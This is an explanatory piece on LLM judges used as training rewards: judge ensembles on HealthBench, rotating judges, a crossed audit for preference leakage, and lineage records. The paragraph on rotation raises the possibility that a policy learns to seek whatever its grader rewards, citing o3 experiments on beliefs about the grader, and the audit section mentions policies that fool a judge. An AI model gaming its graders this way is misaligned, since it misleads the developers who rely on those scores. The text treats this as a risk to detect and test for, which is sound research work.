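Most research on panels uses them to evaluate finished models. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) used one during training. They first trained the pretrained-only version of Qwen3 4B with GRPO on medical questions, producing a separate policy with each of five judges and using the same rubrics throughout. GPT-4o-mini then graded the policies on 3,931 English prompts from HealthBench, a set of health questions with rubrics. The team also ran a smaller test on 1,000 of these prompts, with answers cut off at 1,024 tokens.

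| Judge during training | Full test | Test with short limit | Average length in characters, short limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 25.7 | 26.6 | 1,610 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 29.6 | 31.0 | 3,016 |
| Qwen3 235B | 30.9 | not reported | not reported |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.2 | 20.8 | 4,742 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.8 | 31.7 | 4,260 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.9 | 29.6 | 3,869 |

On the full test, the choice of judge made a difference of 4.3 points, slightly more than the worst judge's policy gained over the starting policy. But the ranking of the judges depends heavily on answer length. The gpt-oss policy came third on the full test but fell below the untrained model under the short limit, which cut off 97% of its answers. The lengths are approximate, since the paper gives 2,930 characters for the GPT-4o-mini policy in its text and 3,869 in its table. Adding a length penalty to training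 with GPT-4o-mini shortened answers to 1,815 characters and raised the score on the short test from 29.6 to 31.4.

The team then trained policies with pairs of judges. The simplest method averaged the two ratings. A more elaborate one used the probability each judge assigned to each rating from 1 to 5, and gave more weight to the more confident judge. For example, if one judge assigns all its probability to 4 and the other splits its probability evenly between 2 and 4, the second judge's expected rating is 3 with a variance of 1. Its weight is therefore 1/(1 + 1), half the first judge's, and the combined rating is 3.67 instead of the plain average of 3.5.

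Either method could also drop answers on which the judges disagreed by more than a set share of the scale, usually 30%, or 1.2 points on a five-point scale. Each dropped answer received the average reward of the others in its group, so GRPO neither reinforced nor discouraged it.

| Pair of judges | Better judge alone | Both judges | Both, with disagreements dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 33.8 | 30.7 | 34.7 |
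| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 33.9 | 33.0 | 36.4 |

Averaging two judges produced a policy that performed between the policies trained with each judge alone, as one would expect if the weaker judge diluted the stronger one. When cases where the judges disagreed were dropped, both pairs produced a better policy than their stronger judge did alone. The policy that scored 36.4 also did best on all seven HealthBench themes, whereas DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini had each been stronger on different themes.

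It's unclear how much the dropping contributed. With Gemini and DeepSeek, the team tried four thresholds on the smaller test, and only one beat plain averaging. Dropping 5% of answers gave 33.0, but dropping 2% gave 27.3 and dropping 9% gave 30.1. These uneven scores suggest that results vary a lot between training runs, which the published HealthBench intervals don't capture because they cover only the choice of test prompts. However, the same threshold also did best with DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, which makes pure luck less likely. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions with known answers, the team repeated the training five times. The best ensemble scored 41.2% and the best single judge 40.6%, which isn't a significant difference.

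In another test, GPT-4o-mini alone supplied the reward and DeepSeek only helped decide which answers to drop. This setup scored 34.2, barely above the 33.9 for GPT-4o-mini without dropping answers. Most of the gain to 36.4 therefore seems to need both the combined reward and the filter.

The filter also does not distinguish real disagreement from differences in severity. In four further runs that paired GPT-4o-mini with a newer DeepSeek model, it dropped about a quarter of the answers, and GPT-4o-mini had rated 99.6% of those higher than the other judge had. If one judge rated every answer 1.5 points higher than the other, the filter would drop them all, even though the judges ranked them identically and GRPO would have cancelled the difference. Subtracting each judge's group average before comparing ratings should avoid this.

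Sometimes the harsher judge was right. One rubric required answers to say that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow, but one answer concluded that doing so could be justified. GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99 out of 5 and DeepSeek rated it 1.96. The filter dropped the answer because the judges disagreed, so the policy was not trained to avoid it. Liu and colleagues warn that the filter may discard answers with safety problems that only one judge notices, and that it does not remove biases all the judges share.

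### Rotating judges

Rotation differs from using a panel because each answer needs only one judge. The training toolkit *AgentTune* (2026) includes a mild version, which picks a judging prompt at random for each call so that a policy can't adapt to one fixed wording. The judge stays the same, so any preference that doesn't depend on the prompt may remain. Evidence about panels gives some idea of what rotating the judges would do.

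If a developer picks a judge at random for each group of eight answers, and GRPO subtracts the group's mean score without dividing by the standard deviation, the training adjustment for each answer is proportional to its score minus the mean. Averaged over many groups, these adjustments are the same as those from averaging the judges' scores. Rotation should therefore act like a noisier version of plain averaging that needs only one judge per group. If so, the Gemini and DeepSeek result is discouraging, since plain averaging did worse than DeepSeek alone. Rotation also doesn't let the developer discard cases where judges disagree, unless a second judge reads the answer.

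All eight answers in a group need the same judge. If the developer split a group evenly between two judges and one was 0.2 harsher, its four answers would score 0.2 lower for reasons unrelated to their quality. GRPO would push them down relative to the others, and the difference in severity, which normally cancels, would add random noise to training.

The formula for a policy trained with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ shows how far rotating judges could dilute a bias. If a judge gives a style a bonus of $b$, training under that judge alone multiplies the odds of the style by $e^{b/\beta}$, or about 7.4 when the bonus is twice $\beta$. Alternating equally with a judge that has no such preference halves the average bonus, so the odds rise by a factor of only 2.7. If the second judge has the same preference, the factor stays at 7.4. Liu and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, and in that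 case even a small average bonus can keep pushing the policy in the same direction.

Switching judges once, halfway through a run, may work less well than switching often. A policy that learned to use bold headings from the first judge could keep using them through the second half of training unless the second judge marked them down. A judge that scores answers the same with or without headings doesn't train the policy to stop using them.

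The same reasoning applies between generations. In the earlier recursion, each model passed on 80% of its bias and each generation added 1 point, so the bias levelled off at 5. If a biased judge and a neutral one took turns, only every other generation would add a point, and the bias would eventually alternate between about 2.8 and 2.2. This requires a judge that is neutral on this preference, and a judge from a different company isn't necessarily neutral.

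#### What rotation costs

Average rewards can jump when the judge changes, even if the policy stays the same. To keep results comparable, a developer can have a fixed judge that never supplies rewards score a sample of outputs throughout the run. The developer can also check that judge against human-scored anchors.

Rotation may also bring in weaker judges. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two small policies with either Qwen2.5 3B or the stronger GPT-OSS 20B as the judge. In one table, the policy trained with GPT-OSS 20B scored higher in 15 of 16 matched comparisons, by up to 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the final grader was GPT-OSS 120B, a close relative of GPT-OSS 20B, so family preference could explain some of the difference.

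A judge's usefulness also depends on more than its accuracy. In the same study, GPT-OSS 20B was less accurate when giving ratings from 0 to 10 than when giving true-or-false verdicts in all four settings tested, yet the ratings produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. This is probably because the finer scale produced fewer ties, so GRPO had more differences to learn from. A somewhat less accurate judge might therefore be worth including if it separates answers that the usual judge scores alike.

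A less obvious risk is that rotation might encourage reward-seeking. Under several judges, a habit that only one of them rewards is reinforced less, while a policy that can work out what its current judge rewards could do well under all of them. This would be easiest if each judge always handled the same kind of task, because the policy could then identify the judge from the prompt. Assigning judges at random removes that clue, but it may still favour a general habit of looking for whatever graders reward. This is conjecture, but a developer could test it by training policies with and without rotation, then giving copies of each policy opposite beliefs about their grader, as in the experiments on o3.

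### A crossed audit

To find out what a policy has learned from its judge, a developer can train matched policies under two judges and have both judges score both policies. The policies should start from the same weights and use the same prompts, rubrics and settings. An unrelated judge and people who don't know which policy wrote which answer should also score them. These numbers are invented:

| Policy | Judge A | Judge B | Unrelated judge | Blind human raters |
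|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62 | 61 | 63 | 64 |
| Trained under A | 78 | 70 | 71 | 70 |
| Trained under B | 71 | 75 | 72 | 71 |

Let $S_{tg}$ be the score of the policy trained under judge $t$ when judge $g$ grades it. The interaction between training judge and scoring judge is

$$I = (S_{AA} - S_{BA}) - (S_{AB} - S_{BB})$$

Judge A scores its own policy 7 points above the other policy, and judge B scores it 5 points below, so the interaction is 7 − (−5), or 12 points. If the judges agreed on the gap between the policies, the interaction would be zero. A harsher judge would lower both policies' scores equally, and a better policy would score higher with both judges, so neither severity nor quality alone can produce this result.

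The human scores show how much each judge contributes to the 12-point difference between them. People scored the policy trained under judge A 1 point below the one trained under judge B. Compared with that gap, judge A favours its own policy by 8 points and judge B favours its own by 4. The preference leakage score can't be used to separate these two contributions. The unrelated judge gives the same gap as people here, but it won't always.

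The interaction can't detect a preference that A and B share, but comparing scores from before and after training can help. The policies gained 6 and 7 points according to the human raters, but 8 and 9 according to the unrelated judge. This difference may mean that all three judges reward something that people don't. It could also mean that the unrelated judge uses a wider range of scores than people do, so the developer should compare how the judge and the raters score the same anchor answers.

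A large interaction could appear without inheritance if the policy had simply found a way to fool A, so the developer should check whether A already favoured the same feature before training began. Any two judges differ in many ways besides ancestry, so the developer would need several related and unrelated judges of similar accuracy to attribute the interaction to lineage. Each comparison also needs several training runs. If the interaction varied between pairs of runs with a standard deviation of 6 points, four pairs would give a standard error of 3 points.

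Liu and colleagues carried out part of such an audit. GPT-4o-mini had served as both a training judge and the HealthBench grader, so they had an unrelated model, GLM-5.3-Flash, regrade the same answers.

| Judge during training | Graded by GPT-4o-mini | Graded by GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, disagreements dropped | 36.35 | 35.45 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.81 | 33.15 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.89 | 30.80 |
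| GPT-4o | 33.54 | 28.47 |

GPT-4o-mini gave almost equal scores to the policy trained under it and the one trained under DeepSeek, while GLM put DeepSeek's 2.35 points ahead. The policy trained under GPT-4o dropped even further relative to DeepSeek's when GLM did the scoring. This pattern would appear if the policies trained under GPT judges had learned something that those judges like and GLM doesn't. The evidence is only suggestive, because neither DeepSeek nor people graded the policies and the comparison seems to rest on one training run per judge. The ensemble's lead over the best single judge was similar under both graders, at 2.5 points under GPT-4o-mini and 2.3 under GLM.

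Checking with an outside judge can also strengthen a result. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, used OpenAI judges to improve the prompts of a research agent built on GPT-5.4. On 500 new tasks, the reward rose by 0.079. When they rescored 12 of those tasks with Claude Opus 4.8, the gain was 0.129, compared with 0.069 under the OpenAI judges. The gain should have shrunk if the new prompts had mainly matched the OpenAI judges' preferences. But 12 tasks are too few to show that the improvement was larger under Claude. The experiment also changed the agent's prompts, not its weights, so it provides little evidence about what training passes on.

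### Lineage records

A developer can't choose an unrelated judge without knowing which models have already influenced the policy. A lineage record would list, for each stage of training, which models wrote the answers, labelled the preferences, filtered the data and scored the policy's output. It should also name the rubric writer and the base model of any reward model. Filtering belongs on the list because it can carry a trait into an unrelated model.

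Lumer and colleagues published a short list of the models they used in each role, with dated versions. GPT-5.4 was the agent, GPT-5.5 rewrote its prompts, and GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4-mini judged the results. Readers can see from the list that all four models came from one company, which is why a check by Claude was useful. The version dates matter because a judge's severity can change between releases.

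The record needs to go back more than one step, because GPT-4o still favoured its students' students in the preference leakage experiments. A record listing only the direct teacher, a Mistral model, would have made GPT-4o look unrelated. For closed models, the developer can usually trace the lineage only as far as the company's name, and should mark the rest as unknown rather than assume independence.

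Even a complete record of a judge's lineage shows only where a preference could have come from. The judges Kohli found most similar belonged to different families, and Llama judges showed little favouritism towards their own family. A developer can use the record to rule out close relatives of the training judge, then have the remaining candidates score answers that humans have rated. The developer can then choose the candidates whose mistakes and style preferences overlap least with the training judge's.
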